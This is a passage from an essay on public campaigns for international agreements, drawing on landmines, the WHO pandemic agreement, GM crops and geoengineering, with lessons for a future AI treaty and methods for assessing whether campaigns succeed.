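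Open data avoids some of these dangers because people can study it without leaking secrets. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. Bansak described other possibilities, such as an app that would turn phones into a network of earthquake sensors to detect nuclear tests. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose that governments wanting to show they are keeping a promise publish the evidence themselves, perhaps with independent observers present.

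A government can also use open data to mislead by staging what it lets cameras record. In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, Al-Sayed (2022) noted a growing impression that more transparency would almost surely make the world safe from nuclear danger. One reason to doubt this is that China kept building its missile silos after pictures of them became public.

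### What people could notice about AI

An AI agreement would raise the same problem, because people without technical training could notice quite a lot but would often be unable to explain what they had noticed.

| What someone might notice | Who is well placed | What they usually could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice or a biased decision | Users, parents, patients, teachers | Whether the fault is rare or widespread |
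| An intrusion by an AI agent | Staff of the organisation under attack | Whose model it was, or whether a person directed it |
| A large new data centre | Neighbours, builders, electricians | What the chips inside are computing |
| Skipped tests or a hidden incident | Employees, contractors, cleaners who overhear a meeting | How dangerous the model is |

Building sites are the easiest for citizens to watch. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, working with Memphis residents, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had applied for permits for 15. Thermal images then showed at least 33 turbines giving off heat. The residents were worried about air pollution, but an inspector could use similar images to estimate a site's computing power. If each advanced chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site drawing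 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 chips.

The pictures would not show whether those chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. That difference matters for a treaty that would limit training, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. More efficient methods could also let developers build dangerous models in an ordinary-looking building with a small staff. Melman's argument would then be weaker, as it is for a few hidden warheads.

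Members of the public can already report problems with AI in several places. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public archive whose editors check submissions, though most of its entries come from the news. In the European Union, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, can complain to a national authority. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the state's emergency office to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. These reports are limited to critical incidents, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, so wrong advice from a chatbot would not normally count.

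Employees know more than outsiders about what their companies are doing, but they also risk more by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. California now forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, but only if the employees' jobs include managing such risks. Other workers, such as electricians, would have to rely on more general laws.

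European rules cover more people than California's law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who learn of a breach of the AI Act through their work, including contractors and former staff. The European Commission opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the EU rules protect people who report to authorities within the EU, and neither they nor California's law gives anyone a right to inform an international agency. A Kenyan who labels data for an American company might know about a problem and have no protection under either.

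Even without a treaty on superintelligence, campaigners could ask governments to work together in ways they don't yet, for example by recognising one another's whistleblowers and passing on reports of incidents that affect another country. Governments would need a way to remove trade secrets and instructions that could help an attacker from the reports, and someone to decide which of thousands of reports deserved a reply.

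### When members leave a treaty

Even good monitoring cannot keep a government in an agreement. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five are close to Russia, which never joined, and they said security in their region had changed. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

The treaty requires six months' notice, which gives opponents of a withdrawal time to campaign, and the parliaments voted on leaving. But Finland's parliament voted to withdraw by 157 to 18, and Lithuania's by 107 to none. To change those results, a campaign would have had to persuade dozens of legislators in a few months, in countries where people feared an invasion. The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is in an armed conflict, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine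 Monitor considers the suspension unlawful.

The campaign responded by defending the ban and looking for new members. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) described unprecedented challenges but stressed that the treaty was still growing. ICBL-CMC (2025), the campaign's parent organisation, called the treaty "stronger than ever in numbers" in a press release, with 166 members. That was true in early December 2025, but the total included the five states that had already given notice that they would leave. Without those five, and with Lebanon, which has since joined, the treaty has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

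Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition, published on 24 November, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, up from 6,279 the year before. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported that at least 1,955 of them died. About 84 per cent were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) called the total the highest since 2020 and attributed it partly to new use and production of mines.

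The withdrawals cannot explain this increase, because none took effect until the last days of 2025. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Many of the victims in Syria were civilians returning home after the Assad government fell. The total also includes people injured by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not ban.

In 2025, teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). But members missed their target of finishing clearance by that year, and the United States, one of the largest donors, froze its funding for the work, UN News (2025) reported.

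The withdrawals may take years to affect casualty figures, because mines do not injure people while they are in storage. Landmine Monitor also covers countries outside the treaty, so its researchers can keep monitoring the five that left. But the treaty no longer requires those governments to report how many mines they hold or where they have laid them.

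## When public pressure blocks or misdirects coordination

Opponents of an international agreement can petition, protest and go to court just as its supporters can. For example, subscribers sued AI companies over an alleged slowdown. A campaign against an agreement often attracts both people who are wrong about what it contains and people whose objections negotiators ought to answer.

### The campaign against the pandemic agreement

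In December 2021, WHO members began negotiating an agreement on how to prepare for pandemics and share vaccines. Opponents organised before there was a full draft. *Do not sign any WHO Pandemic Treaty*, a petition on the UK Parliament's website, gathered 156,086 signatures calling for a referendum. The British government refused in May 2022, replying that a treaty would bind Britain only after ratification and that Britain would keep control of its own restrictions. MPs debated the petition in April 2023. A later petition to leave the WHO received 104,974 signatures but was not debated because, according to UK Parliament, MPs had recently discussed the subject.

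Other campaigns spread online. Reignite Democracy Australia, a group that had opposed lockdowns, claimed that the proposals could override Australia even if it voted against them. Jeffery judged this claim false in *WHO "pandemic treaty" will not rob Australia of its sovereignty*. In the United States, an anti-abortion group shared a video claiming that the WHO would be able to impose lockdowns and mask mandates, and in the same post asked people to sign a petition to "Defund the WHO", according to PolitiFact's *False claim resurfaces about WHO pandemic treaty*.

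In May 2025, CitizenGO, a conservative campaign group based in Spain, parked a bus outside the UN in Geneva with a slogan calling the WHO pandemic agreement a "UN power grab". *Is the pandemic treaty a 'UN power grab'?* (Jerving, 2025) quotes CitizenGO representative Sebastian Lukomski: "We want our governments, who we elected, to call the shots." The agreement does not conflict with this reasonable principle, since Article 22 denies the WHO any authority to change national laws or order lockdowns ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

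Several of the false claims were close to a real dispute.

| Claim | What governments agreed | The real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO could impose lockdowns or vaccination | It gets no such power | How to make governments keep promises they would rather ignore |
| The rules would bind countries that voted against them | The agreement binds only states that ratify it | Amendments to the WHO's separate health regulations do bind members that fail to opt out in time |
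| Britain would have to give away a fifth of its vaccines | Manufacturers that sign contracts would reserve about a fifth of their output for the WHO in a pandemic emergency | Which companies must sign, and when |

Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would donate at least 10 per cent of their output and sell the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. If a company made 50 million doses a month and set aside 10 million, a country that had ordered 50 million would wait about a week longer for the last of them. A British voter could reasonably object to that delay, but it is very different from the WHO seizing the country's stocks. Think Global Health (2024) argued that the exaggerated claim of seizure led Britain to resist this part of the text. The writers had advised the WHO's leadership and so were not neutral, but the draft supported their reading.

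CitizenGO later told supporters that their pressure had produced the clause protecting sovereignty. That is plausible, since negotiators would have had little reason to specify that the WHO could not order lockdowns unless people had been saying it could. If so, the campaign got governments to state a limit they had always intended.

Many supporters of the agreement thought it was too weak. Human Rights Watch's *WHO* (2025) called it a landmark but criticised it for lacking an enforcement mechanism and concrete duties to provide money. Governments will set up a body to help members carry out the agreement, but the body must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations.

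### Adopted but not open for signature

Governments missed their first deadline for the pandemic agreement in May 2024, mainly because rich and poor countries disagreed over sharing vaccines and the technology to make them, according to another article in Think Global Health (2024). They adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). Slovakia, whose prime minister was hostile to the agreement, had asked for the vote but abstained.

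No country can sign the pandemic agreement yet. Governments left the details of sharing to an annex, which they must adopt before the agreement opens for signature. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). In May 2026, governments gave themselves up to another year to finish the annex, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). In November, they were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

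The annex would set the terms for how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs, and how companies share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Most developing countries want companies to sign a binding contract before they receive a sample or sequence. African governments remember waiting for COVID-19 vaccines while rich countries bought most of the supply. Several richer governments have been reluctant to require contracts at that stage, partly because they want researchers to get genetic data quickly and with few conditions.

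Some have proposed a hybrid system with both open and controlled access. Pakistan objected that this would "preserve the commercial privileges of a handful of manufacturers", according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the Third World Network, which sides with the developing countries. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) explains that the African governments prefer a model in which countries or regions keep the samples and data, and companies sign for access. Their objection delays the agreement, just as a petition against it could, but they are trying to make it fairer.

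The sovereignty campaigns may have mattered more in Washington. All 49 Republican senators demanded in 2024 that President Biden withdraw support for the agreement, and on his first day back in office President Trump ordered officials to stop negotiating it. In July 2025 his administration rejected the changes to the WHO's health regulations, and Eagle Forum's *We Stand Up for Freedom* (2025) celebrated the rejection as a victory. But Trump had already tried to leave the WHO in 2020, before negotiations on a pandemic agreement began, so the campaigners were probably asking for something he already wanted.

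### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have added or altered, often to help the plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began growing them on a large scale in 1996, and shipments reached Europe the same year. That March, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, which made it harder for officials to reassure people about GM food.

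Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Environmental groups, consumer organisations, churches and farmers campaigned against it, and Britain's big supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. People called the halt in approvals a de facto moratorium because the EU never formally adopted a ban.

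European and many developing countries also wanted an international rule. In January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, which lets a country refuse imports of living GM organisms when scientists are unsure what harm the organisms might do. Exporters need the importing country's consent before they first ship seeds for planting, but grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter procedure. The protocol took effect in 2003 and has more than 170 parties. The United States, Canada and Argentina, then the leading exporters of GM crops, never joined.

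Those three countries challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU denied, and that this had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 product approvals at issue (WTO, 2006). It rejected the complainants' other claims about the moratorium but found that bans by individual EU countries lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. It also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the complainants had not joined it, so a treaty that campaigners had helped to win was little use to the EU in the dispute.

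GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, defended the moratorium as a justified precaution in *Cut and dried?*. It argued that the delay allowed the EU to introduce important safety rules, including food tracing, which had become central after BSE. The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, once the new rules were in force, and shoppers could now see from a label whether food contained GM ingredients.

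The complainants accused the EU of protecting its own businesses (Our World Is Not For Sale, *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*). American industry groups said the moratorium had cost exporters about $300 million a year (CORDIS, *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*), though they had an interest in a high figure. Later research also weakened the case for keeping the crops out. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than other foods. A 2014 review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 per cent and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent.

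A short pause was easier to defend than the national bans that followed. In 1999 regulators had only a few years of experience with the crops and had just misjudged BSE. Governments that kept banning a product after EU scientists had assessed it needed better evidence, which the panel found they lacked.

European caution about GM food also had effects elsewhere. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American GM maize offered as aid. Its president called the maize poison, and officials feared that GM plants in Zambian fields would damage exports to Europe. European shoppers, whose caution contributed to that fear, did not bear the consequences of the refusal.

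The result was different rules in the United States and the EU. In 2018 American farmers planted about 75 million hectares of GM crops, while farmers in the EU planted about 0.1 million, nearly all in Spain. Yet the EU still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya for animal feed, and exporters have to keep unapproved varieties out of their shipments. European campaigners could influence supermarkets and governments that needed European customers and votes, but they had no such influence in the United States.

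### The balloon that never flew

A successful campaign can also stop one project without changing the rules for others. Harvard scientists designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. They planned to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They scheduled a flight to test the equipment, without releasing dust, for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden.

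Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) reports that the Saami Council, which represents them, learned about the flight from a campaign network, not from the scientists. The council objected to the lack of consultation and to the project's aims, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. More than 30 indigenous organisations then asked Harvard to abandon the project. Harvard did so in 2024, and the council welcomed the decision.

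The Saami had good reason to complain that Harvard had not consulted them. Australian researchers had consulted a local indigenous organisation before testing a way to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, and that experiment went ahead with an observer from the organisation present. *Dimming the midnight sun?* argues that Harvard's failure to consult drove the Saami Council towards groups that opposed geoengineering altogether.

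But other work on geoengineering continued. In 2025 a British government agency announced £56.8 million for 21 climate cooling projects, and the Israeli-American company Stardust Solutions raised $60 million, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that experiments in public view have met strong resistance while similar ones advance less visibly. One of the scientists leading SCoPEx said that if they tried again, "we won't be open in the same way", according to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*.

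International rules on geoengineering remain patchy. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted a decision that Inside Climate News' *UN Sessions on Solar Geoengineering Trigger Unease* calls a de facto ban, with an exception for small-scale research. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

Switzerland proposed a scientific expert group on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024. African governments wanted a public store of information instead and repeated their call for an agreement against using the technology, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *African Countries Call for the Non-Use of Solar Geoengineering*. Legal Planet's *The Global Conversation About Solar Geoengineering Just Changed* (2024) reports that the United States wanted scientists to report before governments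 discussed rules. The talks ended without a resolution. Campaigners could not reasonably have expected the cancellation of one balloon project to produce a treaty, but they had stopped a relatively open project while more secretive ones continued.

### Five failures and their early signs

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Nobody can point to the clause behind a popular claim | Tie each claim to a dated draft and correct mistakes publicly |
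| A demand aimed at the wrong actor | The recipient could agree and the risk would barely change | Add a request to whoever can make the rule |
| Partisan capture | All the sponsors come from one party | Recruit a sponsor from another party before the launch |
| A paid campaign posing as grassroots | Hidden donors, identical messages, people who don't remember signing | Publish donors and contact a sample of signatories |
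| A symbolic win that ends attention | Nobody knows the date of the next decision | Set aside money and people for the follow-up in advance |

Corrections can fix false beliefs, but they may not change the opinions that go with them. In 2021, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa reduced false beliefs, and that most of the effects were still detectable after two weeks. In an earlier American study with Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, they found that correcting Trump's false claims made people's beliefs more accurate but did not change their opinion of him. Someone who distrusts the WHO because of lockdowns may likewise accept that the WHO cannot order a lockdown and still oppose the treaty. Asking that person what safeguard they want would be better than sending another fact-check.

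The Saami Council wanted to stop the flight and appealed to its organisers, who alone could cancel it. Campaigners who wanted to stop geoengineering everywhere needed governments to act, and some went to the UN. Similarly, if residents oppose a data centre because they fear advanced AI, their local council can refuse permission, but the company can build in another county. The residents would also need to ask legislators for limits that apply to every site.

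Partisan capture happens when voters come to see a cause as belonging to one party. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, American students judged a welfare proposal mainly by its content when they did not know who supported it. Once they knew where the parties stood, they tended to follow their own party, even when they would normally dislike the policy. It is therefore worth making some compromises on wording to gain sponsors from more than one party, especially for a treaty that needs US Senate approval.

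Fake grassroots campaigns, often called astroturfing, can overwhelm an official consultation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many in the names of people who had never agreed to it. A 19-year-old student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. Officials could have found the problem quickly by writing to even a few hundred of the supposed commenters.

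A campaign funded by a company or a wealthy donor is not necessarily fake. Health Policy Watch's *Anti-WHO Convoy Heads to Geneva* traced the backers of one protest to an American institute, an alternative health group and Swiss nationalists who had demonstrated against COVID-19 laws. These organisations had strong views and supported the protest under their own names. The tobacco growers' association that cigarette companies used against the tobacco treaty was more misleading, because it claimed to speak for farmers.

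A campaign's supporters find it hard to recognise a symbolic win because they are tired and want to celebrate. The pandemic agreement made headlines as a historic treaty a year and a half ago, but no country has been able to sign it since. Even a treaty in force can lose members, as the landmine ban has, but Landmine Monitor's researchers kept working after reporters had moved on.

### How AI campaigns could go wrong

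AI campaigners are divided over which harms matter most. Some focus on harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, surveillance and low pay for data workers. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that talk of powerful future minds exaggerated what the products could do and distracted from these harms and the companies responsible for them. Campaigners who fear extinction answer that fixing bias would not prevent it and that no later law could repair it. AI has become much more capable since 2023, which weakens the charge of exaggeration, though people harmed by today's systems still need a remedy.

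There is some evidence against the claim that warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract from immediate harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less worried about immediate harms. But the experiments measured the concern of ordinary readers, and a minister with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant to give may still have to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and immediate harms.

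A government can exploit the division by granting the easier demand. If it requires labels on AI-generated images, it can claim to have acted on AI, and legislators may lose interest in the other campaigners' demand for testing of the most powerful models. Each group can guard against this by saying publicly, before any bill appears, which of the other's demands it supports and which measures it would consider insufficient.

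Both sides of the debate over regulation have rich backers. Technology investors fund Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received a gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A legislator who receives a thousand letters from either side could ask the campaign's organisers where their money came from and phone a few of the letter writers. Campaign groups could make this easier by naming their large donors and disclosing whether any of them hold shares in AI companies.

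AI is not yet a partisan issue in the United States, judging by the AP-NORC poll and the range of people who signed the superintelligence statement. But Sanders and Casar, who announced the bill to ban superintelligence, are both on the left. If the bill's sponsors all remain on the left while Trump campaigns against global rules, Republican voters who now worry about AI may start to see the ban as a Democratic cause.

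Opponents of an AI agreement could easily repeat the claims about the WHO. The leaders who signed the September 2026 declaration only asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution, so it would be false to say they surrendered control of AI to the UN. Supporters would be just as wrong to say the declaration bans superintelligence. If governments start drafting a treaty, they could state early which powers the new institution would not have. The pandemic negotiators did this, and although the protests continued, ministers had a sentence they could quote.

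SCoPEx also suggests that if campaigners criticise mainly the companies that publish alarming test results, other companies will have an incentive to test less or keep quiet. Legally requiring every developer to report the same kinds of results would remove that incentive. But, as with GM crops, one region may adopt the requirement while another refuses, and an accident in the second could still affect the first.

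Governments might also adopt an AI treaty and leave its hardest terms for later, as they did with the pandemic agreement. They could promise to control dangerous models but leave the definition of "dangerous" to a later annex. Before calling the treaty a success, campaigners would need to know whether countries could sign without the annex, when negotiators had to finish it, and which rules would apply if they missed the deadline.

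## Judging whether a campaign made a difference

Campaigners who say they succeeded may mean that people paid attention, that governments signed an agreement, that somebody behaved differently or that the danger shrank. Often one of these happens without the others. The pandemic agreement got plenty of attention, but no country can sign it yet. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is in force, although none of its parties has nuclear weapons. Anyone assessing a campaign, including its own organisers, needs to decide which outcome they are testing, because evidence for one proves little about the others.

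### Tracing a decision back to a campaign

Suppose a group says its supporters persuaded a foreign ministry to back compulsory reporting of AI incidents. An assessor could check the claim in five steps:

1. State the claimed effect precisely enough that it could be wrong. "We raised awareness" can hardly fail, but "the ministry changed its position in June because of our meetings" can.
2. List rival explanations, such as a serious incident, pressure from an ally, a new minister or lobbying by a company that wanted the rule.
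3. Trace the steps from the campaign's action to the decision, with names and dates.
4. Look for evidence that only one of the explanations predicts.
5. Estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. If the ministry would have made the same decision two years later, the campaign gained two years and not the whole rule.

Political scientists call the third and fourth steps process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests for evidence, which differ in whether a true explanation must pass them and whether passing is enough to confirm it. A 2019 addendum recommends newer methods that treat both conditions as matters of degree. In the table, whose figures are all invented, an assessor initially puts the chance that the campaign mattered at 30 per cent.

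| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the campaign mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister praised the campaign in a speech | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | The campaign contacted the ministry before the change | 100% | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| Smoking gun | An internal memo gives the campaign as a reason | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
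| Doubly decisive | A full record of the ministry's reasons includes the campaign | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

Dates alone can disprove a claim, such as the claim that the St Louis baby tooth survey led to Eisenhower's pause in nuclear testing. Proof that a campaign influenced a decision is much harder to find, since governments may keep their memos closed for decades, as they did with those on the nuclear freeze. Failing to find such proof in the first few years is therefore little reason to conclude that a campaign had no effect. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess projects, warns that evaluators rarely have "doubly decisive" evidence, which both confirms one explanation and rules out the others.

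Two explanations can also both be right. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes explanations that exclude each other from those that contribute to an outcome independently. Cheaper propellants and the consumer boycott, for example, could both have helped remove CFCs from American aerosols.

### Influence inside a negotiation

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed a more specific test for campaign groups at treaty talks. In their view, a group has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes what negotiators do. They later developed the approach in a book, Betsill and Corell, in *NGO Diplomacy*, that distinguishes influence on the negotiating process from influence on the outcome. An assessor can look for it in four places:

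- Agenda: did the group get a subject discussed, or change how delegates described the problem?
- Positions: did an important government change its stance after hearing from the group?
- Text: does the agreement contain something the group proposed and governments had not already planned?
- Procedure: did the group gain a lasting role, such as a seat at future meetings or a part in monitoring?

In *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Corell and Betsill (2001) applied their framework to the 1994 convention on desertification and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They found that NGOs had more influence in the desertification talks, where governments wrote a role for local people and campaign groups into the convention. At Kyoto, environmental groups wanted rich countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but governments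 agreed to about 5 per cent by 2008–2012. Judging by the text alone would count this as a failure and miss any delegation the groups pushed into offering more than it had planned.

The indicators work best for influence at the conference itself. They can miss a campaign that changed a delegation's instructions months earlier, or one that led a government to drop a bad proposal because it expected protests. A treaty clause that matches a group's request can also make the group look more influential than it was, if governments were going to adopt the clause anyway. All four indicators could show success even if no government complies with the treaty.

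Researchers can also ask groups about their own influence. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) surveyed more than 400 groups working in five international organisations, far more than anyone could study through archives and interviews. But a group that depends on donations has reason to think well of its own lobbying, and it may not know what else a delegate heard.

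### The campaigns that leave no treaty

Even a careful study of one campaign cannot show how often campaigns succeed. Suppose people start 200 campaigns for treaties and win 10 of them, a success rate of 5 per cent. If researchers write about all 10 successes but only five of the 190 failures, a reader will find 10 successes in 15 cases, or 67 per cent.

This selection bias can also make a tactic look better than it is. Suppose eight of the 10 successful campaigns had a friendly government as a sponsor, and so did 152 of the 190 that failed. The success rate is then 5 per cent both with a sponsor (8 of 160) and without one (2 of 40), but sponsorship would look effective to someone who studied only the successes.

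Some causes never become campaigns. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why advocacy groups campaign against some weapons and ignore others. *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* (Carpenter, 2011) reported that campaigners had overlooked at least as many comparable weapons as had been banned after campaigns since the early 1990s. Landmines and blinding lasers had been campaigned against and banned, but a ban had not been seriously considered for autonomous weapons or depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells.

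Carpenter argued that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which causes the rest adopt. Autonomous weapons soon provided an example. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, established organisations virtually ignored a small group that had been calling for a ban since 2004. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report supporting a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign.

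The campaign against depleted uranium did not get the same support, although veterans and doctors had raised concerns about its dust since the 1991 Gulf War. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, cites a campaign coalition's figure of 400,000 kilograms of contamination in Iraq. Scientists disagree about how much harm the dust does, so the larger organisations may have had good reason to hold back.

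*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) used focus groups to ask staff at leading organisations how they choose issues. When they discussed particular proposals, they most consistently brought up the nature of the issue and relations between organisations in the network. Sudden events matter too, but E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's later book criticised it for not explaining why some events put an issue on the agenda and others go unnoticed.

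AI campaigners usually take the campaigns on landmines, tobacco and ozone as models, and governments signed treaties on all three. To estimate the odds of success realistically, a volunteer would also need to count campaigns that did not lead to a treaty, such as the one against depleted uranium weapons, and some that nobody has written about.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

Selection also makes it hard to judge what a treaty achieves after governments sign it. Suppose 90 per cent of a treaty's members follow its rules, compared with 50 per cent of other states. If 80 per cent of the members would have followed the rules anyway, the treaty raised compliance among them by only 10 percentage points, not by the full 40-point gap between members and other states.

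von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem in an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary transactions such as imports. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that accepting the rule made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. After adjusting for the kind of state that accepts it, von Stein put the effect at 13 points.

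Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the gap came from other choices in von Stein's model, such as how it handled the passage of time. When they changed only the treatment of selection, the estimate for the first year fell from 13.7 points to 9.8. They also compared members with similar non-members and got a result close to the original. They added that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds later.

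*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join, and estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member. At those rates, about half of non-members would pursue them at some point over ten years, compared with 11 per cent of members. However, governments that want nuclear weapons hide it, so the matched countries may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

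Differences between states that join a treaty and states that don't can hide the treaty's benefits as well as exaggerate them. Researchers had found that states that join human rights treaties abuse people more than other states do. Washington Monthly reported that Lupu could probably explain this by the kinds of states that join, without assuming that the treaties made states more abusive.

Global Strategy Lab, a research group at York University in Canada, gathered 224 studies for the broadest review of treaties' effects. It found measurable progress in only one of six policy areas, trade and finance, and none in the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping or security. Enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed likely to help. A treaty can work even if its policy area shows no progress on average, and the NPT may be an example. Still, the review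 gives campaigners a reason to care about enforcement clauses as well as the number of signatures.

### The tobacco treaty by four measures

The WHO's tobacco treaty shows that a judgment of success can depend on which outcome is measured. The treaty won attention, and nearly every country joined. An expert group set up by the treaty's members concluded in *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that the treaty had made a major contribution to national policies, especially in poorer countries with weak rules. Researchers disagree about whether it reduced smoking.

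| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, excluding China |
| Main measure | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25, and quitting at ages 45–59 |
| Starting point | Adoption in 2003 | Ratification by each country |
| Global result | No detectable speeding-up of the existing decline | 24 million fewer young smokers after ten years |

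*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compared actual smoking with a forecast based on earlier trends. Five years after the convention was adopted, adults were smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast. Only a gap of more than 364 would have exceeded the forecast's normal error, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

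The estimate of 24 million in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. It excludes China, which matters because smoking among young people there rose after ratification.

The studies even found opposite patterns in rich and poor countries. Hoffman and colleagues found that consumption fell faster than predicted in high-income countries and ended up higher than predicted elsewhere. Paraje and colleagues found the sharpest improvement among young people in low-income countries, while the decline in high-income countries slowed. The results could differ because one study counted cigarettes and the other counted young smokers, and because both had to assume how smoking would have changed without the treaty. Neither study can show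 how much of any benefit is due to the campaigners, since governments might have adopted some treaty without them.

### What one volunteer might contribute

A volunteer deciding whether to give 100 hours to a campaign can combine these uncertainties in a rough calculation. The volunteer multiplies the harm expected without a treaty by the share of that harm a treaty would prevent, how much the campaign raises the treaty's chances, and the volunteer's share of the campaign's effect. Every input below is hypothetical.

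| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected without a treaty | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share a treaty would prevent | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Rise in the treaty's chances due to the campaign | 0.2 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Volunteer's share of that rise | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

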